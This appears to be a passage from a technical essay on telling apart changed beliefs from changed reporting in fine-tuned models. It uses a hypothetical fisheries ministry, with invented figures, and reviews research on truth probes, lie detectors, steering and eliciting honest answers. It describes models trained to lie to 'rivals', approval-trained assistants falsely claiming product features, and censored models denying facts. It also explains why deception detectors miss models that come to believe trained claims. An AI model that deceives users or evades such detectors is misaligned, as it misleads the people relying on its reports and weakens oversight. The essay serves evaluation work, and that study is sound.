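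The ministry should fit the map on text unrelated to the dispute, because a map fitted on speeches about trawlers might undo the change the ministry wants to measure. It should then recalculate the average scores for true and false statements. Shire and Kim found that one common version of this realignment left the share of harmless prompts that were flagged off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every unit they tested.

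Unlike realignment, refitting gives the probe the right answers again. The probe will then use any feature that separates the labelled statements, including one that the original model lacked. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that truth probes fitted on post-trained versions of OLMo-3 made fewer errors than those fitted on the base model, however many labelled statements they had. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), fine-tuning five models on wrong answers raised the AUROC of refitted honesty probes by 0.162 to 0.275. The models may now represent honesty more clearly, or the probes may be using some other change that training made to the activations. A refitted probe can also hide a real loss by switching to another feature.

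A frozen truth probe often works for plain factual statements. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found very similar truth directions in the base and chat versions of a model, and a probe fitted on the base version transferred well to the chat version. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that post-training reorganised how models represent truth, and moved the representation of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) away from those of other kinds of truth. Advocacy is probably closer to sycophancy than to plain factual statements, so a frozen probe's success on facts such as capital cities is weak evidence that it will still work after advocacy fine-tuning.

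The position a probe reads from also matters. Laubrock fitted probes for a text's authorship and found that post-training changed little at positions inside the text, but reorganised the information at the position where the model forms its answer, and in some models degraded it. A truth probe at the end of a statement should therefore be steadier than one at the start of the reply.

The safest course is to run both kinds of probe on undisputed statements before looking at the trawler claim.

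| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Either can score the claim, and their lifts should roughly agree |
| Fails | Works | Activations have moved, but truth is still readable |
| Works | Fails | The new fit is at fault, perhaps from too few statements |
| Fails | Fails | The model has lost the information, or a linear probe can no longer read it |

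A probe should count as working if it succeeds on subjects outside its training set. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes fitting probes on three of four subject areas, testing them on the fourth, and then applying the frozen probes to fine-tuned models. When the two lifts agree, rotation is an unlikely explanation. They agreed in direction for Sturgeon and colleagues' models trained on harmful medical advice.

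### True answers and expected answers

A probe that works perfectly on undisputed statements may still not track truth. With ordinary facts, the true answer is also the answer the model is expected to give, so the probe could be tracking either one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a simple game to separate them. A system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each question also assigns new letters to the two values, so a probe can't succeed by predicting one particular letter.

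On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A truth probe fitted only on these trials gets the same activations and the same labels as a prescribed-answer probe, so the two are one and the same probe. On rival trials the labels are opposites. Swapping the labels reverses every comparison between a 1 and a 0, so it turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x. On rival trials, therefore,

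AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

If the prescribed answers are the opposite of the true ones, a probe whose AUROC for the truth is close to 0 predicts the prescribed answers almost perfectly. This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model does inside. One would expect the same scores if the probe had been tracking the prescribed answer from the start, so the low AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that the model has hidden or erased the truth.

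Jayabahu trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with rewards until it lied to every rival. A final-layer probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, and so 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so mixing the trials may not explain the whole improvement. But the true bit could clearly still be read from the activations.

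The prompt had stated the bit, so the second probe may have detected a stored copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial again reached 1.000 in a Gemma model, though only in later layers, which makes simple copying unlikely. However, none of the models lied reliably in that version, so it does not fully reproduce the main result. An ally-only probe also does not always reverse. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, its AUROCs for the truth were 0.815 and 0.969.

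The same ambiguity can make refitting misleading. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 15 system prompts about how to treat rivals and fitted a probe on the ally trials of one of them. When frozen and applied to the other 14 prompts, this probe had AUROCs of 0.875 to 1.000 for the truth on rival trials. Probes refitted on each prompt's own ally trials had AUROCs of 0.080 to 1.000. With one prompt, the refitted and frozen probes were both perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. The model's weights never changed, but a tester who relied on refitting would have reported a reversal that the frozen probe did not show.

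Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it, because the same direction may represent something else in a new task. When Jayabahu applied a probe fitted on the game that stated the bit to the game where the model had to infer it, the probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes refitted on the new game reached 1.000, though on a somewhat different set of trials.

Advocacy training makes the ministry's press line the expected answer about trawlers. A probe that tracks expected answers would then score that claim higher even if the model still represented it as false, and the model's belief would wrongly appear to have shifted towards the ministry's side. To check whether the probe does this, the tester needs settled claims on which the ministry has taken a public position, including some where the ministry was wrong.

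| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry asserts it | Its boats were working the bank by 1925 | Its fleet has never exceeded a quota |
| The ministry denies it | Its boats dumped undersized cod in 2011 | Its patrol ship rammed a trawler in 1998 |

With equal numbers of claims in the four cells, a perfect truth probe has an AUROC of 1 for truth and 0.5 for the ministry's position. A probe that tracks the ministry's position has the reverse. The tester can fit the probe on some of these claims and test it on the rest.

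The advocate may have come to believe the ministry's false claims, which complicates the test. It helps to run the test first on the original model, which has had no advocacy training, with an instruction to argue the ministry's case but no evidence for it. If the instruction alone raises the scores of these claims, the probe is probably responding to what the model has been told to argue.

von Klinski and colleagues built test sets for three properties that often accompany truth. In one, earlier examples in the prompt make a wrong answer more likely than the right one. In another, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief. In the third, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction while an incorrect one obeys it. The first test matters most for the ministry, because advocacy training makes the press line more likely as text.

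### A shifted threshold for answering

Sometimes the probe is right about truth and the model's answers are wrong, which looks like concealment. The cause may be much duller. For a yes-or-no question, let

m = log(P(yes) / P(no)),

which is the same log-odds that the ministry already calculates from stated answers. The model prefers "yes" whenever m is above zero. If training adds 3 to every m, the model may say yes to everything while still giving true statements higher values than false ones.

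*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports an extreme mismatch between the answers and activations of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. When asked whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, the model answered yes every time, though only half did. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, so the activations seemed to contain far more information about validity than the answers did.

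But m already separated them with an AUROC of 0.887. Its average was 4.6 standard deviations too high, and moving the threshold by an amount estimated from other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect and brought the average of m close to zero. In a model with 8 billion parameters, m had an AUROC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the probe added very little.

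A wrong answer therefore does not show that the information failed to reach the model's output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which the correct answer Z is 0 or 1, and the model always gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The score for answer 1 is −2 or −1, so the model always chooses 0, but Z can be recovered exactly from that score.

The ministry can check for a shifted threshold by measuring m on statements about fishing whose truth is already settled. Suppose m averages +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones in the original model, and +5 and +1 in the advocate, a general shift of 3. For the trawler claim, m rises from −0.4 to +2.6, so the stated probability rises from 40% to 93%. Subtracting the general shift from m returns the probability to 40%, which leaves no change specific to the trawler claim.

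Advocacy is more likely to lower the threshold for claims that favour the ministry and raise it for claims that favour the neighbour, so the tester should estimate the shift separately for each side. The tester should also repeat the estimate for every prompt, because Villuri and colleagues found that a correction estimated for one wording carried over only partly to others. A minister who reads uncorrected answers will still get the press line. But if m still ranks true claims above false ones within each side, the tester need not suppose that the model is hiding a contrary view that only a probe can find. That suspicion makes more sense when the probe ranks the claims well and m does not. If neither ranks them well, the model may have no contrary view to hide.

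Some researchers misread early gaps of this kind, in which probes were more accurate than models' answers, as evidence that models lie. In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested two older models on three sets of questions. On two of the sets, confident contradictions between the probe and the answer were rare. Besides the calibration differences already mentioned, the probe and the answer were often right on different questions, and combining them did better than the probe alone in four of six tests.

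The comparison also somewhat favoured the probe, because it had learned from many labelled examples and the model had seen none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models on such examples, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two sets and trailed it by 1.7 on the third.

### Planted claims that stand out

A probe may also separate planted claims from ordinary knowledge without showing that the model disbelieves them. Slocum and colleagues counted a planted fact as believed if their standard probes, fitted on general knowledge, scored the false version as true and the original as false. Most facts, except the most absurd, met this test after training on synthetic documents. Yet stricter, adversarial probes could still pick out most of the planted falsehoods.

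The two results are compatible. The standard probe tests whether a claim falls on the "true" side of a general boundary, while the adversarial probe tests for any linear difference between planted falsehoods and truths. Such a difference can come from the wording of the synthetic documents.

Slocum and colleagues planted true facts as well as false ones because otherwise the planted facts would nearly coincide with the false ones, and a probe could succeed by detecting synthetic training text. When they left out the true facts, the probes more easily identified some of the false facts about recent events, so part of the signal probably reflected how the model had learned the facts.

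A tester who overlooks this might reassure the minister that the advocate "knows" the press line is false. The ministry should run the same control with settled claims from its own archive. If a probe fitted to detect the false claims also flags true ones that appear just as often in the speeches, it is detecting the press office's style. Finding no difference would not prove belief either, because a linear probe at one layer can miss information the model stores in another form.

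### Information the model doesn't use

Even a probe that tracks truth perfectly may be reading something that plays no part in the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this on a true-or-false probe for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many simpler features, and ranked those features by how closely they matched the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's answers. The two rankings correlated at only 0.10. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for matching the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

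Jayabahu found a similar mismatch when steering models along probe directions. Steering the reward-trained Gemma model along the direction that recovered the secret bit perfectly made it answer truthfully in at most 2 of 1,000 trials, even when the added vector was larger than a typical activation. In a Gemma model that lied under instruction, the ally-only direction was much worse at recovering the truth but affected the answers far more. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also reports that steering along a general truth direction slightly reduced models' confidence in correct answers relative to wrong ones, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased it.

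Steering does sometimes work. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations of a small model, Pythia-1.4B, towards the answer their probe had read, and raised its accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. This shows that the model can respond to the direction, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on it without steering.

The useful test for the ministry is whether the lift affects a briefing. While the advocate forecasts what would happen if the neighbour's boats left, the tester can subtract enough along the probe's direction to cancel the lift on the trawler claim. If the forecast moves back towards the placebo's, the change the probe detected probably matters to the model's work. If the forecast doesn't change, the lift may have no practical effect, and any slant must have another source. The tester should repeat this with a push of the same size in a random direction and check that the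 text remains coherent, because a large enough push in any direction will change a forecast. A flat probe score doesn't guarantee that briefings are unaffected, since the model may use information about the trawlers that the probe can't read.

### What a probe report should contain

- The statements used to fit the probe, to set the 0 and 1 of the calibrated scale, and to test it, with the chat format, token and layer, and results for neighbouring layers.
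- The AUROC of the frozen and refitted probes on undisputed statements in every model, measured before anyone scores a disputed claim.
- Raw scores for the disputed claims and for average true and false statements, with statements about fishing shown separately.
- The calibrated lift from both kinds of probe in the advocate, placebo and opposite-side models, and its spread across training runs.
- The probe's AUROC for the truth and for the ministry's position, on settled claims where the two differ.
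- The average log-odds of "yes" for each side's settled claims, and how well the log-odds rank true claims above false ones.
- For any probe fitted to detect planted falsehoods, how often it also flags planted truths.
- The effect of steering on a task that depends on the claim, next to the effect of a random direction, or a plain statement that nobody tried it.
- Any disagreement between the frozen and refitted probes. If one shows a rise for the trawler claim and the other a fall, neither supports a conclusion about belief until the tester has explained the difference.

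## Telling a changed belief from changed reporting

By now the ministry may have results that seem to conflict. Suppose the neutral answer about the trawlers has moved a long way, the stock forecast has barely changed, and the two probes disagree. To read them together, let r be the probability the model states and b the probability it works with when it does other tasks. Then

change in r = change in b + change in (r − b).

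The belief shift is the change in the model's belief, b. The reporting shift is the change in r − b, the gap between the belief it reports and the belief it holds. The tester can observe r but has to infer b from tasks, forecasts and probes. Two experiments, one on role-play and one on shopping advice, show how much r and b can differ.

### Models trained to play historical figures

Sturgeon and colleagues needed false statements that differed mainly in whether the character a model was playing would accept them. Darwin, in about 1882, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. If playing Darwin changes only what the model says, its probe scores for both kinds of statement should barely change. The researchers wrote 120 statements of each kind, on matched topics, for each of 15 characters: ten real people and five types, such as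 a 1930s radio engineer.

They compared several ways of producing a character. The lightest were a system prompt and up to 32 biographical questions and answers placed before the conversation. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 replies in character. Open Character Training, a deeper method, started from a short description of the character's outlook. It trained the model to prefer replies that fitted the description over its own replies, then trained it on self-descriptions written in character.

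For contrast, Llama 3.3 70B was also trained on bad medical advice. Narrow training of this kind can cause bad behaviour on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 0% of the time before this training and 6% of the time after it.

Each model then faced three tests. A refitted truth probe measured calibrated lift. In a challenge test, the researchers put a false claim in the model's mouth and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a reasoning test, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

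| Training | Calibrated lift | False claims defended | Later answers that fitted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning mostly changed how the model spoke. Sturgeon and colleagues quote an exchange in which the model playing Darwin asserts that the aether exists, then withdraws the claim when challenged, saying in character that it is not a physicist. The persona models defended 65% of claims that were accepted in the character's time and are still true, but only 14% of those that were accepted then but are false, so they were not simply withdrawing every claim.

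The rows are hard to compare because they report different quantities. The 0.05 is the rise in score for errors the character would have accepted. The 0.12 is the rise for those errors minus the rise for errors the character would have rejected, measured at layer 30. At layer 56, this gap was 0.20 with a refitted probe but only 0.04 with a frozen one. Most of the difference between the probes seems to come from the scale. Keeping the frozen probe's direction but resetting its 0 and 1 using the trained model's own true and false statements gave a gap of 0.39. Deeper character training therefore probably moved the model's representation of truth, but the exact figure is unreliable.

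The last row has a different problem, because the 0.28 and the 56% cover different sets of claims. The 0.28 averages two groups of claims, which denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible for them. The 56% covers all 13 groups tested, including harmless factual errors whose probe scores hardly moved. The model had become more likely to defend claims in general, so the challenge test alone would have suggested that it had come to believe the harmless errors too. Some of the effect was specific to the 13 groups, though, because the model defended only 35% of ordinary true claims.

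The truth direction also rotated during training. At layer 56, the cosine between the directions before and after was 0.82 for persona fine-tuning (about 35°), 0.58 for emergent misalignment (55°) and 0.40 for deeper character training (66°). Sturgeon and colleagues also report a cosine of 0.97 (14°) for persona fine-tuning, but at layer 30, so comparing it with the other two exaggerates the contrast. Rotation doesn't account for the largest lift, since a frozen probe with the original scale gave 0.48 and 0.56 for the two groups of atrocity claims, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 for the refitted probe.

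The amount of training also does not explain how often a model defends its false claims. A model trained on 7,049 examples to play Ada Lovelace defended 3% of its false claims, while one trained on the same number of examples of bad medical advice defended 46%.

For single statements in the persona models, the correlation between probe score and whether the model defended the claim was 0.21, so the score explained only about 4% of the variation. Plausible statements might both score higher and be easier to defend, so the researchers repeated the analysis using how much training had changed each score, and the correlation fell to 0.15. In the misaligned model, there was no link within groups of claims (−0.05). The ministry should therefore compare averages over many claims rather than rely on a probe to determine what the model believes about one sentence.

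Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, especially since the period errors are more plausible than the plain falsehoods used to fit the probes. They also checked whether the truth probe was just detecting what a character would endorse, and found that the direction of a separate endorsement probe was almost unrelated to it (cosine −0.003). A bigger limitation for the ministry is that the character models kept their character's system prompt during the tests, so they were never in neutral mode.

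### Shop assistants trained for approval

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to the ministry's reward training. They had small Llama models, trained on ratings of user satisfaction, act as shop assistants in 3,600 scenarios. In each scenario, a customer wanted a particular feature, such as an OLED screen, and the assistant could see a product table in which the cheapest item had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it.

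Training for approval made an 8-billion-parameter model far more likely to claim that the feature was there.

| What the product table showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The association between the facts in the table and the assistant's claims, measured by Cramér's V, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Cramér's V ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

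To estimate what the assistant believed, the researchers asked it whether the product had the feature, with "1" for yes and "2" for no, and read the probability of the first token. They conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the facts more than confused about them. Their data supports this, since the trained models claimed features much more often even when the estimated belief was low. But they don't give a single number for how far the estimates moved.

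This looks like a reporting shift, and the researchers' control over the facts is a major strength of the experiment. The belief estimate is easier to criticise. It is another stated answer, so approval training could have slanted it too. "Yes" was always option 1, so a general preference for the first option would count as belief. There was no "unknown" option, although that was the right answer in a third of the scenarios. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. The model could also read the facts in the prompt, whereas the information relevant to the ministry's question about cod is partly in the weights that training changes.

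They also calculate a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between estimated belief and a yes-or-no claim. It rose by 0.285 after training. A high index doesn't necessarily mean indifference to truth, because the index can also rise when a model changes how likely something must seem before it asserts it. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it asserts everything it thinks is more than 50% likely, the correlation is 0.87 and the index is 0.13. If it asserts everything it thinks is more than 10% likely, the correlation falls to 0.52 and the index rises to 0.48, though its claims still depend entirely on its beliefs. Before reporting such an index, the ministry should check how often its model asserts claims at each level of belief.

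### Drawing out honest answers

If a model's reporting has changed but its belief has not, asking in a different way ought to bring back the old answer. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tried this on Chinese models trained to censor political subjects. Qwen3 models, for example, often give false answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they have the information. The researchers asked 90 questions on such subjects and compared the answers with over 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model.

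Training on honesty in general worked best on the smaller of two Qwen3 models. Over ten answers to each question, the model stated 73% of the facts about the censored subjects, up from 26%. The training data had no examples about those subjects, so the model must already have had the facts. Showing a model truthful answers to unrelated questions also helped, including in much larger models, but no method removed every falsehood.

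Other tests of these methods are also fairly encouraging. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that the methods helped auditors uncover secrets that three families of models had learned to keep. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of an Anthropic study, reports that general honesty training raised honesty from 27% to 65% across models that made statements they appeared to believe were false.

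Ordinary chat training also made the censored models more truthful, perhaps because any further training undoes some of the censorship. If the ministry gives its advocate honesty training and the answer about trawlers moves back from 78% to 45%, it should check whether the same amount of ordinary chat training moves the answer as far. It should also give the placebo the honesty training, in case honesty training alone changes answers about fishing.

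Getting the warmer-water explanation out of the model shows only that the model can still produce it. A model trained as an advocate may have come to blame the trawlers and still be able to set out the opposing case. The relevant evidence is which explanation it uses when nobody has pushed it towards either.

An easier method is to ask the model to judge its own answer as if another model had written it. In Casademunt and colleagues' tests, this detected falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Asking directly whether the last answer was inaccurate was less reliable, and one model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, also found that models detected lies better when the question was about another AI. They suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking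 character. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that the winner of one track of a lie-detection contest relied on the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript, which suggests that a similar method can compete with much more elaborate ones. The ministry could paste the advocate's briefing into a fresh conversation, leave out who wrote it, and ask the advocate to list its errors.

Lie detectors have done worse on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. Hopkins and colleagues trained a model to detect lies, which raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in its training data, but it reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, a review of the same contest, found that all five linear probes it tested gave reversed readings on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Some newer results are better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports sabotage probes that mostly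 improve with model size and usually exceed an AUROC of 0.90 in the largest models. However, detecting sabotage during a task is quite different from reading a model's belief about cod.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) argue in *Did you lie?* that such tests are hard to interpret because a model trained to say something false may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may have learned a reflex with no belief behind it. They examined seven existing families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most held beliefs that contradicted what they said.

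They therefore built 13 models for which there was better evidence of a hidden belief. One had learned that the user was female but denied knowing this when asked. It still used the feminine form when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. The ministry needs indirect tasks like this one.

On these models, three detectors that did not read the model's written reasoning fell from a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. A judge that did read the reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. If a detector flags a claim, the ministry has good reason to examine it further, but it can conclude little when a detector doesn't flag one.

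### Why a conflict detector misses a changed belief

A perfect lie detector would still miss a belief shift, which is the ministry's worst case. Such a detector looks for a gap, r − b, between what the model reports and what it treats as true. Suppose both were 0.43 before training. After a pure reporting shift, r is 0.78 and b is still 0.43, so the detector finds a gap of 0.35. After a belief shift, both are about 0.76, and the detector correctly finds no gap because the model is reporting what it believes.

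The detector's signal may weaken even as the problem gets worse. If training changes the model's answer first and its belief later, the gap between them might go from 0.35 to 0.17 to 0.02 while the answer barely moves. A tester who watched only the detector would correctly conclude that the model was becoming more honest, but a minister would still get an unsound briefing because the model had come to believe the answer it was trained to give.

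In an experiment reported in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026), probes nearly always detected a conflicted model but largely missed one trained to endorse the reasons for the same behaviour.

Comparing a model's answers in two contexts has the same weakness. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it states when asked neutrally. After advocacy training, the neutral answer may have drifted too, so a model that repeats the position it was trained to promote in both settings would pass. A contradiction doesn't prove the model is lying either. Hopkins and colleagues note that a prompt assigning a role may change what the model believes while it plays that role. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that many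 of the difficulties with activation-based detectors also affect follow-up questions such as "did you just lie?"

The ministry can avoid this problem because it has the original model. If the advocate's belief has shifted, its reports will still match its belief, but that belief will differ from the placebo's. The ministry can then use forecast scores to check whether the new belief is more accurate.

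### Patterns to expect

The table compares an advocate with its placebo. "Honesty methods" refers to general honesty training and to asking the model to judge its own answer as if someone else had written it.

| | Neutral answers | Tasks and challenges | Scored forecasts | Truth probes | Honesty methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy confined to its mode | No drift | No change | No new lean | No net lift | Little effect |
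| Reporting shift | Drift towards the ministry | Tasks change little, and the model drops the claim easily | Any lean shrinks when the model knows it will be scored | Little net lift | Answers move back |
| Belief shift | Drift towards the ministry | Tasks follow the claim, and the model defends it more than control claims | A lean remains, or accuracy improves if the model learned something true | Lift with both frozen and refitted probes | Answers stay shifted |
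| General damage | Control questions drift too, in no steady direction | More contradictions on every subject | Lower resolution for both sides | True and false statements harder to separate | No steady effect |
| Mixed results | Drift on some claims or prompts only | Some tasks follow the claim and others don't | Lean depends on the subject or prompt | Frozen and refitted probes disagree | Answers move part of the way back |

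The tester should leave a column blank unless its instrument has passed its own controls, even if the other columns show clear results.

The columns shouldn't be given equal weight, because a single habit of favouring the ministry could change the neutral answers, the forecasts and the replies to challenges together. Agreement between a probe and a planning task that never mentions the dispute is stronger evidence than agreement between two ways of asking about trawlers.

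Results will probably often fall in the mixed row, so the tester should fill in the table separately for the causes of the decline, the tribunal and the fishing history before giving the model an overall label.

### Three ministry models

Suppose the ministry trains three advocates from the same original model. The imitation model learns to copy press officers' replies, the archive model trains on decades of white papers, and the rewarded model learns from ratings of how convincing its answers are. Each has four training runs and its own placebos, and for simplicity the placebo averages are the same for all three. Runs of the same model differ by up to 0.03 in probability, 0.04 in lift and 2 points in forecast lean. All the figures are invented.

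| | Placebo | Imitation | Archive | Rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral answer: trawlers caused most of the fall | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Stock recovers in ten years if the boats leave | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Defends the trawler claim when challenged | 12% | 17% | 61% | 63% |
| Defends control claims when challenged | 14% | 16% | 18% | 59% |
| Net lift, frozen probe | 0 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
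| Net lift, refitted probe | 0 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Lean in scored forecasts, in points | 1 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Lean when told about the scoring | 1 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Neutral answer after honesty training | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The neutral answers are almost identical, so a before-and-after comparison of direct answers would treat the three models as the same case.

The recovery forecast gives a rough estimate of b. The tester asks the placebo how likely recovery is on each assumption, and it answers 0.65 if the trawlers caused most of the fall and 0.12 if they didn't. A model that believes the claim with probability b should then forecast recovery with probability

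R = 0.65b + 0.12(1 − b), so b = (R − 0.12) / 0.53.

For the placebo, this gives 0.43, the same as its direct answer. The estimate is less precise than the forecast because an error of 0.03 in R produces an error of nearly 0.06 in b.

| | Drift in the answer | Estimated b | Change in b | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Archive | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
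| Rewarded | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The imitation model shows a change in reporting. Its answer rose by 0.35, while its estimated belief rose by only 0.04, within the noise. It drops the claim about as easily as it drops control claims. Neither probe detects a rise, and honesty training removes most of the drift. Its forecasts lean by 8 points until it is told they will be scored. The minister still can't rely on the model's ordinary answers, but its old assessment seems recoverable.

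The archive model shows a belief shift. Its recovery forecast has risen by almost exactly the amount its direct answer implies, it defends the trawler claim far more than control claims, and the two probes give consistent results. A conflict detector would find almost nothing. The 11-point lean measures error against real outcomes, so the archive made the model's forecasts more one-sided rather than more accurate on the questions tested. Without that result, the shift might have been explained as learning from good catch records, if the archive held any.

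It is unclear whether the rewarded model's belief changed or only its reporting. Its high defence rate is weak evidence of belief, because the model has become less willing to back down on any topic. The frozen probe shows no lift beyond the noise, while the refitted probe shows a lift of 0.19. Perhaps the model half believes the claim and its truth direction has rotated, as happened in deeper character training. Or it may have learned to give the answer raters liked, and the refitted probe may be detecting that expected answer.

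The recovery forecast of 0.44 is ambiguous in the same way. It implies a belief of 0.60 only if the model still connects trawlers and recovery as the placebo does. A model that had become more optimistic about anything the ministry promises could give the same forecast with its belief unchanged at 0.43. It might forecast a 0.76 chance of recovery if the trawlers were to blame and 0.20 if they weren't, and 0.76 × 0.43 + 0.20 × 0.57 ≈ 0.44.

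The next test is therefore to ask the rewarded model for those two conditional forecasts, in fresh conversations and several wordings. If it answers close to 0.65 and 0.12, about half of its drift is probably a belief shift. If both answers have risen to around 0.76 and 0.20, the forecast gives no evidence that its belief about the trawlers has changed. The test requires a few dozen prompts and no further training.

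If the answers fall in between, the tester can describe an unnamed fishery with the same catches and water temperatures and ask what caused its decline. A model that has only learned to give the answers the ministry's raters prefer would have no reason to favor either cause. If it still attributes the decline to the boats more than the placebo does, training has changed how it weighs the evidence. If it doesn't, the tester should check the refitted probe on settled claims where the ministry was wrong, since the 0.19 may reflect the ministry's position rather than the truth.

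## How much drift is acceptable

A drift of 0.35 on the trawler question, like the imitation model's, is clearly too large for a model that briefs a minister. Most real results will be less clear-cut, and the ministry will have to decide how much drift to tolerate. That decision is separate from detecting drift, because a tester with enough questions and training runs could detect a drift of 0.002 that would never affect anything, while a tester with too few could miss a drift of 0.2.

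The limit should apply to drift from the original model rather than from the placebo, because the minister's briefings change whatever the cause.

### Three possible limits

The strictest rule allows no detectable drift on settled facts. The argument for it is that the ministry gains nothing from a model that starts getting them wrong, and that new errors about herring or capital cities suggest wider damage. The rule is also easy to apply because the answers are already known.

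However, a larger test can detect smaller drift, so the ministry should state what its test can rule out. If the advocate makes no new errors on n independent questions, the 95% upper limit on its rate of new errors is about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 questions and 1% for 300. More importantly, this rule doesn't cover the cause of the cod decline, which isn't settled, so a model could pass and still give the minister the press line on that question.

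Another rule is to accept any drift no larger than the noise floor, the variation between placebo models trained with different seeds. Nobody would reject a model because its developer used a different seed, so it seems unreasonable to reject the advocate over a change of the same size. The rule also doesn't require the ministry to guess which decisions the model will influence.

The rule's main weakness is that a careless training recipe, which makes the models vary more, gets a looser limit. Random variation also tends to cancel out across answers, while advocacy drift does not. If changing the seed moves 100 answers by about 0.03 each, independently and in random directions, their average typically moves by about 0.003. If advocacy moves them all by 0.03 towards the ministry, the average moves by 0.03. Applying the rule properly also takes many training runs. If the limit is one standard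 deviation of the variation between runs, even an advocate with no net drift would need about 18 runs, and the placebo as many, for an 80% chance of showing that it met the limit.

Under the third rule, drift is acceptable if it is too small to change a decision in the intended use. Suppose the neighbour offers a settlement that gives the ministry's fleet 45% of the catch. Winning at the tribunal would give it 60%, and losing 30%. If the ministry wins with probability p, going to the tribunal gives the fleet an average of 30 + 30p percent, which beats the settlement only if p is above 0.5. If the model's estimate of p drifts from 0.42 to 0.46, the minister should still settle. If it drifts from 0.48 to 0.52, the minister will refuse the offer. If 0.48 was right, the fleet then gets 44.4% of the catch on average instead of 45%.

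The average loss from a drift of d can't be more than 30d in this case, because a drift changes the decision only if the correct probability was within d of the 0.5 threshold. More generally,

margin = largest acceptable average loss / difference between the best and worst outcomes.

If the ministry can accept an average loss of 1.5 percentage points of the catch, the margin is 1.5 / 30 = 0.05. A drift of 0.35 could lead to a loss of 10.5 points. The formula gives a much smaller margin when the worst outcome is a disaster, such as a collision between patrol ships, so even a small drift in the probability of a rare event may be unacceptable.

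This rule depends on knowing how officials will use the model. A margin set for one settlement may be too loose if they consult the model on hundreds of licences and quotas, because small losses in the same direction add up. This is still probably the best rule for the tribunal and the trawlers, since it is the only one of the three that accounts for the harm a wrong answer would do. The noise floor is still useful for deciding when to investigate, because drift above it probably has a cause other than chance. The ministry should look for that cause even if the drift is small enough to accept.

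### Different limits for different questions

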